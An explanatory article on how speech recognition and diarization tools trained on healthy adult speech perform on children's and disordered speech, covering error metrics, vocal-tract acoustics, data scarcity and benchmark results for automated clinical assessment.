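# Speech-processing tools trained on healthy adult speech: how they perform on child and disordered speech, and what that means for automated assessment

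## What do these tools do, and how are their mistakes counted?

Speech-processing tools are programs that identify who spoke in a recording, when they spoke, and what words they used. Engineers trained most of them on typical speech, meaning the speech of healthy adults with no speech, voice or language disorder. Clinicians, schools and researchers now also use them to assess young children and people whose illness has changed the way they talk. These speakers can sound very different from the adults in the training recordings.

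A clinician might record a ten-minute play session with a four-year-old and upload the file to software that returns the child's words and a score, such as the average number of words per utterance (a stretch of talk that ends at a pause or a change of speaker). Doing the same job by hand takes an experienced speech-language pathologist seven to eight minutes per minute of speech, according to a figure cited in *Automatic Screening for Children with Speech Disorder using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, the ten-minute session would take well over an hour.

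### From recording to score

The first step, voice activity detection, lists the start and end times of each stretch of speech in the recording, leaving out silence and toy noise. Diarization then divides those stretches by speaker. Most diarization programs return anonymous labels (speaker A, speaker B), so another program has to work out which label belongs to the child. Tools made for child recordings can label each speaker's role directly. The voice type classifier in *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) sorts each stretch into one of four classes: the child with the microphone, another child, a woman or a man.

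Automatic speech recognition uses a program called a recognizer to turn each stretch of speech into written words. Forced alignment matches a transcript to the audio and finds when each word or sound starts and ends. Researchers can align a careful human transcript if they have one, but when the whole process is automated, the only transcript is the recognizer's, which includes its mistakes.

Once each word has a time and a speaker label, a program can calculate words per minute and words per utterance, or count repetitions and consonants that the child replaced with others. Some measures don't require a transcript. In *ChildVox* (2026), a benchmark for models of children's sounds, the researchers calculated utterances per minute from diarization alone, and the rate rose with the language level that experts had assigned to each child, from pre-verbal communication up to word combinations.

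The last step turns error counts into a score. Liu and colleagues automated the Redmond Sentence Recall test, in which a child repeats sentences. Their software transcribes the child's speech with WhisperX, which adds word timing to OpenAI's recognizer Whisper. It then matches the transcript to the prompts, counts the edits needed to make them identical, and marks a pass or a fail. A teaching tool for student clinicians, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* (2025), goes further by using a large language model to produce diagnostic hypotheses and a severity rating from the error patterns in a Whisper transcript.

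Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so errors in one step can cause errors in the next. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*. They used play and storytelling recordings of children aged three to five, and interviews from the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a standard autism assessment, with children who were eight and a half on average. On the interviews, diarization followed by recognition gave a word error rate (defined below) of 28.6%, which fell to 22.1% when they replaced the software's speaker boundaries with the reference ones. Recognition followed by alignment also lowered the word error rate, to 22.4%, but the diarization error rate almost doubled, from 19.2% to 36.7%, because the aligner was fitting wrong words to the audio. A single model that they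 trained to output words, speakers and times together beat both orders on the interviews. On the play recordings, reference boundaries brought no gain, which Xu and colleagues attributed to noisy human labels.

The diarization-first chain in that study discards any segment shorter than 0.2 seconds, so a very quick "no" may never reach the recognizer.

A system can detect some of its own early failures. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of this kind, built to rate therapists' skills at a university counselling centre and tested on more than 5,000 recordings. If the audio is too noisy, or the two voices are too alike to separate, the therapist gets an error message instead of a report. Without such a check, the therapist couldn't tell from the score whether the early steps had worked.

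### The speakers, and who assesses them

Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder in which weak or poorly coordinated muscles make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. Stroke, Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy and brain injury can all cause it. *Dysarthria in Adults*, from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for US speech-language pathologists, gives estimates of 44–88% for people with Parkinson's disease and 22–58% for people with an acute stroke.

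Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. The speech muscles may work normally, but the person has trouble finding words, building sentences or understanding them. *Aphasia*, from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD), gives the example of a person who says "book book two table" to mean that there are two books on the table. A correct transcript keeps those words as spoken, because a speech recognizer that turns them into a grammatical sentence removes the symptom from the transcript.

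Dysphonia is a disorder of the voice itself, which becomes hoarse, breathy or strained, or is lost completely. About a third of people have it at some point in their lives, according to *Dysphonia (Hoarseness)* (Hoover, 2018), a summary of a US clinical guideline. NIDCD lists causes including colds, shouting, growths on the vocal folds, vocal fold paralysis and Parkinson's disease. One illness can cause several of these disorders at once, as Parkinson's disease often does with dysarthria and dysphonia.

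A speech sound disorder is a child's persistent difficulty in producing speech sounds correctly for their age. Hearing loss, a cleft palate or a motor disorder can cause it, but in other children the cause is unknown (ASHA, *Articulation and Phonology*). Most children can say almost all speech sounds by age four, but "th" is among the late ones, along with "z" and "v" (ASHA, *Speech Sound Disorders*), so a four-year-old who says "tree" for "three" may be developing normally.

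Speech-language pathologists use automated measures to screen children and reduce transcription. In reading tests, software counts the words a pupil reads aloud correctly in a minute. Autism researchers want to know who said what and how the other person responded. Clinicians who follow a neurological disease record the same patient repeatedly to see whether speech is getting worse or therapy is helping.

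Clinicians traditionally assess speech by ear. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025) describes them rating voices on scales such as GRBAS, which covers overall grade, roughness, breathiness, asthenia (weakness) and strain. This is slow and costly, and clinicians can disagree considerably about which disorder they are hearing. The human judgements used to evaluate software are therefore somewhat unreliable too.

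### Counting wrong words

To score a recognizer, someone first makes a reference transcript by hand. A program then finds the smallest number of edits that turns the reference into the recognizer's output. There are three kinds of edit: a substitution (S) replaces one word with another, a deletion (D) drops a word, and an insertion (I) adds one. With N words in the reference, the word error rate is

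WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference transcript of a child's speech is "three little pink pigs" and the software returns "tree little pigs are". The software has substituted "tree" for "three", deleted "pink" and inserted "are". Three errors over four reference words give a WER of 3/4, or 75%. A program could also match the two transcripts position by position and count three substitutions ("tree" for "three", "pigs" for "pink", "are" for "pigs"). The total is the same but the breakdown by type is different, which is a reason to trust totals more than breakdowns.

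WER can exceed 100% because the number of inserted words has no limit. If a child says only "pigs" and the recognizer returns "big is good", it has made one substitution and two insertions against a single reference word, so the WER is 300%. If it had returned no words, the WER would have been 100%. Long insertions are often hallucinations, meaning fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the recording.

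Character error rate and phoneme error rate use the same formula as word error rate, but count characters or phonemes (speech sounds) instead of words. If the reference is "three" and the tool outputs "tree", the word error rate is 100%. The output drops one of five letters, so the character error rate is 20%, and replaces one of three phonemes, so the phoneme error rate is 33%. The phoneme error rate matters more for assessing pronunciation, provided that the reference records the sounds the child made and not the ones the child was aiming for.

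In conversation, the software can also transcribe a word correctly but attribute it to the wrong speaker. Xu and colleagues count these attribution errors separately and add them to the numerator, which gives a multi-talker WER. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many WER variants into those that penalise speaker confusion and those that ignore it. If a clinician says "pink" during a play session and the software attributes the word to the child, a variant that ignores speakers counts no error, even though the word is wrongly included in the child's vocabulary.

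### Counting wrong seconds

Diarization doesn't produce words, so its error rate is based on how much time the software labels incorrectly. A false alarm is time that it labels as speech when nobody is talking. Missed speech is speech that it fails to detect, and confusion is speech that it assigns to the wrong person.

DER = (false alarm + missed speech + confusion) / total true speech time

If a recording contains 100 seconds of speech, and the software misses 10 of them, gives 12 to the wrong speaker (confusion) and marks 8 seconds of non-speech as speech (false alarm), the diarization error rate is 30%. If the software's speaker labels are anonymous, the scoring program first matches them to the real speakers in the way that gives the lowest error. *Diarization Error Decomposition Under Pause Annotation Ambiguity* (Horiguchi, Delcroix and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for each instant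 that also covers overlapping talk. Let R be the number of people talking, H the number in the software's output, and K the number who appear in both. Missed speech is R − H if that is positive, false alarm is H − R if that is positive, and confusion is the smaller of R and H, minus K. The error rate is the sum of all three over the recording, divided by the sum of R, so a second in which two people talk at once counts as two seconds of speech.

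DER also has no upper limit, because false alarms occur outside true speech. If a shy child speaks for 20 seconds in ten minutes and the software mistakes 25 seconds of squeaking toys for speech, those false alarms alone bring DER to 125%.

The error rate also depends on conventions that readers seldom see. The makers of Playlogue, the play recordings in Xu and colleagues' study, divided the error by the whole length of the audio, including silence. By that method, the 30 seconds of error in the example above would be 10% of a five-minute file. The rate for a set of files also depends on how they are averaged. The manual of pyannote, a widely used diarization toolkit, has an example with an error rate of 51.6% for one file and 73.3% for a shorter one. Pooling all the seconds gives 58.7%, while a plain average of the two rates gives 62.5%.

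Pauses affect DER the most. Horiguchi and colleagues scored one system on the same adult meeting recordings against two sets of labels. The original labels run straight through short pauses, while the tighter ones, made by forced alignment, leave them out. DER rose from 11.9% with the original labels to 31.9% with the tighter ones, and nearly all the increase was false alarm. The effect should be especially large for speakers who pause often, as many people with aphasia do, though the experiment used only ordinary meetings.

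### What an average leaves out

WER gives every word the same weight. If a child says "I don't want it" and the transcript reads "I want it", the WER is only 25%, but the meaning is reversed. Leaving "um" out of a four-word sentence also gives a WER of 25%, but does no harm unless the clinician is counting hesitations.

An average over speakers hides differences in their error rates. On the autism interviews, Xu and colleagues' best model had a multi-talker WER of 21.7%, but the rate was 8.4% for the adults and 35.0% for the children, who are the ones being assessed. DER has a similar weakness because it depends mostly on whoever talks most. If a clinician speaks for 90 seconds and a child for 10, and the software attributes everything to the clinician, DER is only 10%, even though none of the child's speech was attributed to the child. The Jaccard error rate, which *A Review of Speaker Diarization*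 (2021) presents alongside DER, averages the error rates of the individual speakers. In this example it would be 55%, the average of 100% for the child and 10% for the clinician. *The Conversational Short-phrase Speaker Diarization (CSSD) Task* (2022) proposes a measure that counts a mistake on a short phrase as much as one on a long sentence. This suits recordings of small children, who often answer in a word or two.

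A tool with a high error rate can still be useful. If it transcribes "three little pink pigs" as "tree little pigs are", the WER is 75%, but the utterance length is still correct at four words. Something similar happened with Xu and colleagues' play recordings. The children's multi-talker WER was 48.4%, yet words per minute from the automatic transcripts correlated at 0.975 with the figure from human ones, with means of 41.4 and 42.6 respectively. Measures that rely on utterance boundaries agreed less closely. The average utterance lasted 1.15 seconds according to the software and 0.80 seconds according to the reference, and the correlation was 0.53.

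Clinicians worry more about the opposite case, in which the recognizer corrects a child's error. A child says "tree little pink pigs", the recognizer writes "three little pink pigs", and the reference transcript, which records the intended words, agrees. WER is zero, but the pronunciation error is missing from the transcript. Liu and colleagues considered Whisper-based recognizers unsuitable for the Edmonton Narrative Norms Instrument, a storytelling test whose scoring depends on the child's own forms, because Whisper often writes the expected word instead. Human transcribers also do this to some extent. The software scored children about three points lower than people did on the sentence recall test, and pathologists told Liu and colleagues that this was partly because clinicians use context to guess at words a child pronounces unclearly.

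## Why do models trained on healthy adults misread other speakers?

A speech recognizer uses both the sound itself and how likely each word is to follow the words before it. Models trained on healthy adult speech fit children and patients poorly on both counts. The mismatch in sound begins with physical differences between speakers.

### Short vocal tracts and high voices

Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, producing a buzz that consists of the voice's pitch frequency and its whole-number multiples, the harmonics. The vocal tract, which is the throat and mouth above the larynx, strengthens the harmonics near its own resonances and weakens the others. Phoneticians call the buzz the source, the vocal tract the filter, and the resonances formants. Speakers change one vowel into another mostly by moving the tongue, lips and jaw, which shifts the formants.

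The simplest model of the tract is a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. If c is the speed of sound and L the length of the tube, the nth formant is

Fn = (2n − 1) × c / 4L

and the first is F1 = c/4L. With c = 350 m/s, a tube of 17.5 cm, the usual textbook length for a man, resonates at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A tube of 11 cm resonates at about 795, 2,386 and 3,977 Hz. In *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*, the researchers ran the calculation backwards and estimated the length of children's vocal tracts from their formants.

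A five-year-old's vocal tract is about 11 cm long. *Anatomic development of the upper airway during the first five years* reports scan measurements of 10.8 cm for boys and 11.1 cm for girls of that age, compared with 16.0 cm for men and 14.1 cm for women. These lengths run from the front teeth to the vocal folds and leave out the lips, which is one reason the men's figure is below 17.5 cm.

Formants fall by different factors as a child grows up, probably because the throat and mouth grow unevenly. Vorperian, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Corner vowels in males and females ages 4 to 20 years*, found that the first formant of the vowel in "bead" was 1.42 times as high in four-year-old boys as in men, while the fourth formant was 1.57 times as high. Software therefore cannot fully turn a child's voice into an adult's by scaling all the frequencies by the same factor.

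High pitch also makes formants harder to measure. A man speaking at 100 Hz has harmonics at 700, 800 and 900 Hz, so a formant at 795 Hz falls almost exactly on one of them and is easy to locate. A child speaking at 300 Hz has harmonics at 600 and 900 Hz and none in between, so an estimate of the same formant tends to drift toward 900 Hz. *Formant measurement in children's speech based on spectral filtering* (2016) tested its method on simulated speech of a two- to three-year-old, because only a simulation supplies the true formants for comparison. It also mentions breath noise and weak upper harmonics, which blur the pattern further.

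Children also speak less consistently than adults. Vorperian and colleagues asked 190 speakers aged 4 to 20 to say some words twice, and the two versions became more alike with age. *Acoustics of children's speech* (1999), based on recordings of 436 children and 56 adults, reports that the lengths of speech sounds reached adult values at around age 12, and the variability of each speaker's pitch and formants perhaps two or three years later. Some of the formant variability must be measurement error caused by the wide spacing of harmonics in children's voices. Young children also swap some speech sounds for others.

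### When illness changes the filter or the source

Dysarthria mainly affects the movements that shape the vocal-tract filter. Its effects depend on which part of the nervous system the illness has damaged. *Characterizing Dysarthria Diversity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rowe, Gutz and colleagues, 2022) describes the patterns clinicians recognise. Many patients have a mixture of them.

| Type | Problem with movement | Typical effect on speech sounds |
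|---|---|---|
| Flaccid | Weak muscles | Weak "p" and "k"; air escapes through the nose, so "toe" can resemble "no" |
| Spastic | Stiff muscles | Distorted "s" and similar sounds; "sigh" and "shy" become hard to tell apart |
| Ataxic | Poor coordination | Mistimed voicing, so "d" and "t" become confusable |
| Hypokinetic (as in Parkinson's disease) | Small, slow movements | "p", "t" and "k" turn into a faint hiss; vowels drift toward "uh" |
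| Hyperkinetic (as in Huntington's disease) | Excess movement | "t" or "z" in place of "d" |

Recognizers' errors sometimes match these patterns. Rowe and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Shor and colleagues of a recognizer fine-tuned to speakers with ALS, which typically causes a mixture of flaccid and spastic dysarthria. "P", "k" and "f" were among the sounds it dropped most often, and "m" and "n" accounted for 17% of its substitutions and insertions. Weak muscles and air leaking through the nose would produce such errors. But the match doesn't show that they did, because nobody varied the nasality to see whether the errors changed. Rowe and colleagues found few studies of this kind, partly because most datasets pool the types of dysarthria.

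Speaking rate, stress and rhythm change as well. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) says all these features violate the acoustic assumptions of conventional recognizers, which is a reasonable argument rather than an experimental result. A long pause can also make software cut the speaker off too soon. The same patient's speech also varies. Ataxic speakers may say a sentence differently each time, fatigue can change speech within a day, and the Parkinson's drug levodopa can improve articulation and voice quality.

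In dysphonia the problem is in the source, and the filter may work almost normally. If the vocal folds vibrate irregularly, the harmonics lose their even spacing, and if the folds don't close properly, breath noise covers part of the pattern. The extreme case is a person who has had their larynx removed and speaks by releasing air from the oesophagus. In *Acoustic assessment of erygmophonic speech of Moroccan laryngectomized patients*, the pitch analysis produced many errors for these patients and none for speakers with a larynx, but the patients' vowels kept their formant structure. Their formants were somewhat higher than usual, probably because the operation shortens the working part of the vocal tract.

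Dysphonia should therefore impair word recognition less than dysarthria of similar severity, since formants and consonants carry most of the information about words. The effect should be greatest where a distinction depends on voicing, as between "bit" and "pit". Both predictions are inferences from acoustics, as the Moroccan study measured voices but did not run a recognizer on them.

### What an encoder learns from adults

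The first part of a modern recognizer, the encoder, converts each short slice of audio into a list of numbers that represents the sound. One widely used encoder, wav2vec 2.0, first learns from recordings without transcripts. The training procedure hides stretches of audio and adjusts the network until it can use the surrounding audio to identify what is missing. Engineers then train it further on transcribed speech. According to *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025), both stages used read speech for the large version of wav2vec 2.0, and the transcribed part was 960 hours of adults reading aloud. Whisper's training set was far larger, at 680,000 hours, but its make-up is not public.

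Training lowers the average error over all its recordings, and a small group hardly affects that average. Suppose 99% of the hours come from adults, with an error of 5%, and 1% from children, with an error of 40%. The average is 5.35%. Halving the children's error would lower the average to 5.15%, but cutting the adults' error from 5% to 4.8% would lower it by the same amount, so training doesn't favor the much larger improvement for children.

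The encoder therefore learns categories that fit adult sounds. In a man's speech, a first formant near 800 Hz belongs to an open vowel like the one in "hot". The 11 cm tube also has its first formant near 800 Hz in a neutral position, as for the first vowel of "about", but its second formant is far too high for a man's "hot". No vowel that a man produces has this combination, so the encoder has to assign the sound to a category that doesn't fit.

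Singh and colleagues ran four recognizers on the same recordings of schoolchildren and compared which utterances each got wrong. The most similar errors came from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which share training data, and Whisper's errors were the least like the others'. This suggests that training data affects which errors a model makes, but wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also have similar designs, so the comparison can't show whether data or design caused the similarity.

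Better evidence comes from experiments that alter the speech itself. An older method, vocal tract length normalization, rescales each speaker's frequencies to reduce the effect of tract length. It was already standard in children's speech recognition when *Transfer Learning from Adult to Children for Speech Recognition* (2018) appeared. Researchers have since also made adult training speech more childlike, as in *Spectral Modification Based Data Augmentation For Improving End-to-End ASR For Children's Speech* (2022). *Fundamental Frequency Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation for Child Speech Recognition* (2021) focused on pitch, and its altered data improved recognition of child speech by models first trained on adult speech.

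Adding variety to the training speech does not always help a recognizer with children's speech. In *An Investigation on Applying Acoustic Feature Conversion to ASR*, Liu, Li and Lee (2022) converted the same amount of adult speech into child-like speech by several methods and trained a new recognizer on each result. Some conversions brought no gain. The distribution of pitch values after conversion was an important indicator of quality, but the output of a separate model trained to tell adults from children was a poor one. Taken together, these experiments indicate that pitch and formants are causes of the errors on children's speech, but they don't show how much of the gap remains once both match.

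### How likely words fill the gaps

Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, describe a typical recognizer as an acoustic component, which scores the sounds, and a language component, which scores word sequences before any sound comes in. A decoder combines the two scores to choose the transcript. In symbols,

P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

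The first factor on the right measures how well the audio fits the words, and the second measures how common that word sequence is. Recognizers like Whisper have no separate language component. Their decoder predicts each piece of text from both the audio and the text so far, so it is harder to tell how much each influences the result.

Suppose a man with ataxic dysarthria is telling a story and says, "He left his goat at the door." "Goat" and "coat" differ mainly in how soon the vocal folds start vibrating after the tongue releases the first consonant, and his timing is unreliable. Suppose also that "coat" is 100 times as likely as "goat" after "he left his". If a healthy adult says the sentence clearly, the sound might favour "goat" by 1,000 to 1. Combining the two ratios gives odds of 10 to 1 for "goat", and the transcript is right. If the man's blurred consonant favours "goat" by only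 5 to 1, the odds become 20 to 1 for "coat", and the recognizer writes a fluent, sensible sentence with the wrong word.

Now suppose he says, "He milked the goat." The consonant is just as blurred, but "goat" is much likelier than "coat" here, so the transcript is correct. Expectations about which words are likely help the model interpret unclear sounds when people say ordinary things, but lead it to the wrong word when they don't. Patients with aphasia, and children who are still learning grammar, often say things that few healthy adults would. If the sound carries almost no information, the output depends almost entirely on expectation, which is one way hallucinations arise.

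*Transfer Learning from Adult to Children for Speech Recognition* cites direct evidence that language models trained on children's speech worked better than those trained on adult speech, probably because children build sentences differently. For stuttering, Lea and colleagues only hypothesize that repeated sounds lower the acoustic component's confidence and that repeated words get a low probability from a language component trained on fluent text. They do describe one relevant experiment, in which Mitra and colleagues adjusted a few decoder settings on stuttered speech to favor common voice-assistant phrases. This removed many repetitions from the transcripts.

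Very short utterances are hard for a related reason. A single word has no surrounding words to help a model identify it, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this most affects models built to use long context.

### Telling voices apart

Diarization programs usually turn each short stretch of speech into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Developers train the embedding model on many speakers so that embeddings from the same person are close together and embeddings from different people are far apart. The program then groups stretches whose embeddings are close enough.

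How similar two recordings must be for the program to assign them to one speaker depends on the adults in its training set. Pitch and tract length separate many adult voices, especially men's from women's, but in the data behind *Acoustics of children's speech*, boys and girls began to differ in these respects only at around age 11. The program may therefore place two young siblings close together and count them as one speaker. It may also spread the recordings of one child who whispers, squeals and then talks so widely that it reports two. The acoustic measurements make this explanation plausible, but it is an inference about the embeddings. Li, Lavechin and colleagues (2025) similarly predict, in *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*, that the noise-removal software that sometimes runs first would probably treat most infant sounds as noise, because it was trained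 on adult speech.

### Why the missing recordings are hard to get

Recordings of children and patients are scarce, which limits the obvious remedy of training models on more of their speech. Sheikh and colleagues list 17 collections of disordered speech, six of which are closed to outside researchers. TORGO, a public English collection, has eight patients. The largest group of patients with a voice disorder, 1,356 people, is in a German database that helps little with English or with conversation. More speech is available from school-age children. The My Science Tutor corpus, which Singh and colleagues used, has 470 hours of pupils talking to a tutor, but Whisper's training set is more than 1,400 times as large.

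Recruiting people with atypical speech is slow, particularly for university engineers without direct access to patients. Yue, Barberis and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and practical guidelines for atypical speech data collection*, drew on seven projects, the smallest of which had a single speaker with dysarthria. Children in these projects wandered from the microphone or covered their mouths, and hospital equipment beeped in the background. Therapists had to coax some participants to speak, and the therapists' voices then had to be removed from the recordings. Patients with progressive diseases tire easily, which limits how long they can be asked to speak.

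The recordings then have to be transcribed. Annotators transcribing the one dysarthric speaker needed several rounds of listening, missed faint consonants at the ends of words, and finally asked the speaker to explain the unclear parts. Yue and colleagues recommend starting from a recognizer's draft, and they cite a report that this makes the work four times as fast. But tired annotators may leave plausible but wrong words in the draft, which would carry the old model's errors into the new training data.

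Consent and privacy requirements limit what researchers can share. A voice identifies its speaker even without a name attached, and European data protection law and ethics boards restrict the release of recordings. Parents consent on behalf of small children. Li and colleagues say that parents should be able to pause the recorder or have recordings destroyed, and should know that researchers must report suspected abuse. About 70% of the audio in day-long home recordings isn't speech, so annotators have to search many hours of private audio for a little usable material.

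More data alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Rowe and colleagues point out that good accuracy on mild dysarthria is unlikely to carry over to severe dysarthria, and that a dataset also needs to include the different types of dysarthria and repeated recordings of people whose speech fluctuates. People with the most severe impairments are often the hardest to record and transcribe.

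## How accurately do recognizers transcribe children?

In recent tests, word error rates on children's speech ranged from about 5% to more than 100%. Singh and colleagues report that the best recognizers have error rates below 2% on adults reading audiobooks. Much of the variation in the children's results comes from the children's ages, and most of the rest comes from how much a child says at a time, how noisy the room is, where the microphone is and how many children the researchers recorded.

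Recognizers used to do far worse on children's speech. *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes an earlier test by Kennedy and colleagues in which most recognizers failed to transcribe a single child utterance correctly. The best, from Google, recognized 11.8% of the children's speech when the possible phrases were limited and about 6% when the children spoke freely. Error rates on adult speech were already below 5%.

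### Errors by school grade

Singh and colleagues ran four recognizers on CSLU Kids, a collection in which children from kindergarten (ages five to six) to grade 10 (ages 15 to 16) say scripted words and sentences. They kept only the recordings that contained the target words and nothing else, which left 993 children and 38 hours of speech for testing. The models were wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, MMS (a multilingual model from Meta) and a small version of Whisper. The researchers also fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, meaning that they continued the models' training, on the pupil-tutor conversations of the My Science Tutor corpus (MyST). These are the word error rates for five of the eleven grades, in per cent:

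| Grade | wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | Whisper | Whisper, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 66.8 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 62.8 |
| 2 | 36.1 | 58.3 | 28.0 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 17.5 | 31.7 |
| 6 | 64.6 | 107.9 | 30.3 | 57.2 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 22.4 | 47.2 |

Before fine-tuning, Whisper's error rate fell from 84.6% in kindergarten to 17.5% in grade 4. Inserted words account for 47.4 points of the kindergarten figure, and substitutions and deletions for the other 37.2, so Whisper got about 63% of the children's words right but also added others. Wav2vec 2.0 had a lower error rate but got only about 46% of the words right. For every 100 words the children said, Whisper output about 145 and wav2vec 2.0 about 105. Whisper would therefore be better for identifying the words a five-year-old used, and wav2vec 2.0 for counting them.

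The jump in error rates at grade 6 has little to do with age, because the older children recorded different material, mostly single words, which give a model no context. Between grades 5 and 6, Whisper's error rate rose from 18.7% to 30.3%, wav2vec 2.0's from 22.3% to 64.6% and MMS's from 57.3% to 193.3%. None of the four models deleted any words from grade 6 upwards, because a deletion in a one-word recording requires the model to return nothing, and these models always returned something. For the sixth-graders, MMS returned more than two words for each one spoken.

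The models often failed on different recordings. When Singh and colleagues picked the best of the four transcripts for each utterance, the kindergarten error rate was 42.5%, compared with 66.8% for the best single model. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct transcript, but the result shows that one model can correctly transcribe much of what another gets wrong.

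### Two sets of results that disagree

Singh and colleagues write that fine-tuning on MyST improved recognition of CSLU Kids. The overall error rate fell from 54.0% to 32.4% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 26.3% to 25.2% for Whisper. In their figures by grade, however, fine-tuning made wav2vec 2.0 worse in every grade and Whisper worse in every grade except kindergarten.

The two sets of error rates can't both be right if they describe the same recordings, because an average over all the grades has to lie between the lowest grade's rate and the highest. The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 had its lowest error rate in grade 4, at 45.7%, so its overall rate can't be 32.4%. Similarly, the fine-tuned Whisper's overall rate is given as 25.2%, but its lowest rate for any grade is 31.7%.

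The figures by grade look more trustworthy, because their substitutions, deletions and insertions add up to the stated totals. The overall figures for the fine-tuned models don't add up. For wav2vec 2.0, they sum to 36.0%, not the stated 32.4%. Someone may instead have swapped the labels "open-source" and "fine-tuned" in the figures by grade. That would reconcile the numbers for wav2vec 2.0 but not for Whisper, whose overall error rate before fine-tuning would then be lower than its rate in any grade.

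The improvement is less doubtful on new recordings from MyST itself, where errors fell from 25.2% to 15.6% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 21.6% to 19.7% for Whisper. It is unclear whether the improvement carries over to other children saying other things, and the figures by grade suggest that accuracy may get worse.

### Age, length, noise and pronunciation

A six-year-old has a shorter vocal tract than a ten-year-old and also pronounces words less precisely. To estimate how much each factor contributes to recognition errors, Singh and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Age, gender, pronunciation, vocabulary difficulty, background noise and the number of words in the recording each have an arrow to the recognizer's errors. Age and vocabulary difficulty also have arrows to pronunciation, because children pronounce words better as they grow and tend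 to learn easy words first.

The recordings don't come with a pronunciation score, so the researchers calculated one. Forced alignment locates each speech sound that the child was supposed to say, and a model of speech sounds then gives

score = log [ P(intended sound | audio) / P(most likely sound | audio) ]

The score is zero if the intended sound is also the best match, and negative otherwise. For vocabulary difficulty, they measured how rare each word is in six collections of text.

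They then estimated the average causal effect of each factor, which for a factor X with two values is

ACE = P(error | do(X = 1)) − P(error | do(X = 0))

Here "do" means setting the factor to that value, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. Nobody can set a child's age, so the estimate depends on the arrows being right.

The number of words in a recording and the child's age had the largest effects on errors. For Whisper's substitutions, these effects were −5.1 and −3.3, where a minus sign means that errors fall as the factor rises. Pronunciation and noise came next, at about −1.2 each, and gender had an effect of 0.6. The ranking was similar for the other models, but noise affected MMS much more, and it inserted many extra words in noisy recordings. Fine-tuning halved the effect of age on wav2vec 2.0's substitutions but did not change Whisper's sensitivity to short recordings.

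The exact effect sizes are open to doubt because the graph has no arrow between age and the number of words, yet the two are closely linked in CSLU Kids, where the oldest children mostly said single words. Single words raise the error rate and greater age lowers it, so each factor probably hides part of the other's effect, and both true effects may be larger than estimated. The pronunciation score also partly measures how well a child's voice fits the model that calculates it, so a child who pronounces a word correctly in a high voice could still get a low score. In *Causal Structure Discovery for Error Diagnostics of Children's ASR*, Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) went on to learn the arrows from data instead of assuming them.

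### The On Top of Pasketti challenge

The newest large test is *On Top of Pasketti*, a data science competition run by DrivenData that ended in April 2026. DrivenData assembled 560,000 utterances from several sources, totaling more than 515 hours of children reading, answering prompts and talking freely. Human annotators transcribed them, and 828 people signed up to build recognizers.

Entries in the word track had to transcribe what the child meant to say. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz explain in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that the correct transcript of "uh... eye doh-noh" is "I don't know", so software is not penalized for silently correcting pronunciation. The best entry had a word error rate of 19.4%, and the next two were within half a percentage point of it. This was less than half the rate of Whisper or of KidWhisper, a version of Whisper trained further on MyST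 (*Kid-Whisper*, 2023). KidWhisper's poor result fits the suspicion that training on one group of pupils talking about science does not help much with other children.

For older learners, the winners' error rate was about 8%, which Flasterstein and colleagues describe as adult-level performance. The winning systems still performed poorly with three- and four-year-olds and in classrooms. The overall winner, Kotaro Watanabe, published figures from successive experiments. An unmodified recognizer called Parakeet had an error rate of 32.0% on the public part of the test data and 56.8% on noisy classroom recordings. Fine-tuning it on children's voices cut the public-data rate to 23.5% but left the noisy-classroom rate almost unchanged at 56.1%. The final combination of models had error rates of 18.9% and 48.4%, respectively.

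Isolated words again produced some of the worst results. When one child said "firetruck", the recognizer returned "why do not you wear", a word error rate of 500%.

Contestants measured lower error rates on data they had held back from training than on the hidden test set. *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, by ZFTurbo, reports an error rate of 10.1% on held-back data and 20.4% on the hidden test set. The most likely reason is that the held-back data resembled the training data more closely than the test set did. A school should expect a similar drop from a developer's reported accuracy if its pupils' speech differs from the developer's recordings.

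Entries in the phonetic track had to transcribe the sounds that the child actually made, using the International Phonetic Alphabet. The best entry had a character error rate of 25.6%. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 that the organizers published as an example reached 34.6% on the public leaderboard, according to DrivenData's *New Tutorial*. All three winners of the word track fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR, which uses a large language model to write the transcript. Such models had no clear advantage in the phonetic track, where the winners combined several models built around sound encoders. This makes sense, because likely words are a poor guide to what a child actually pronounced.

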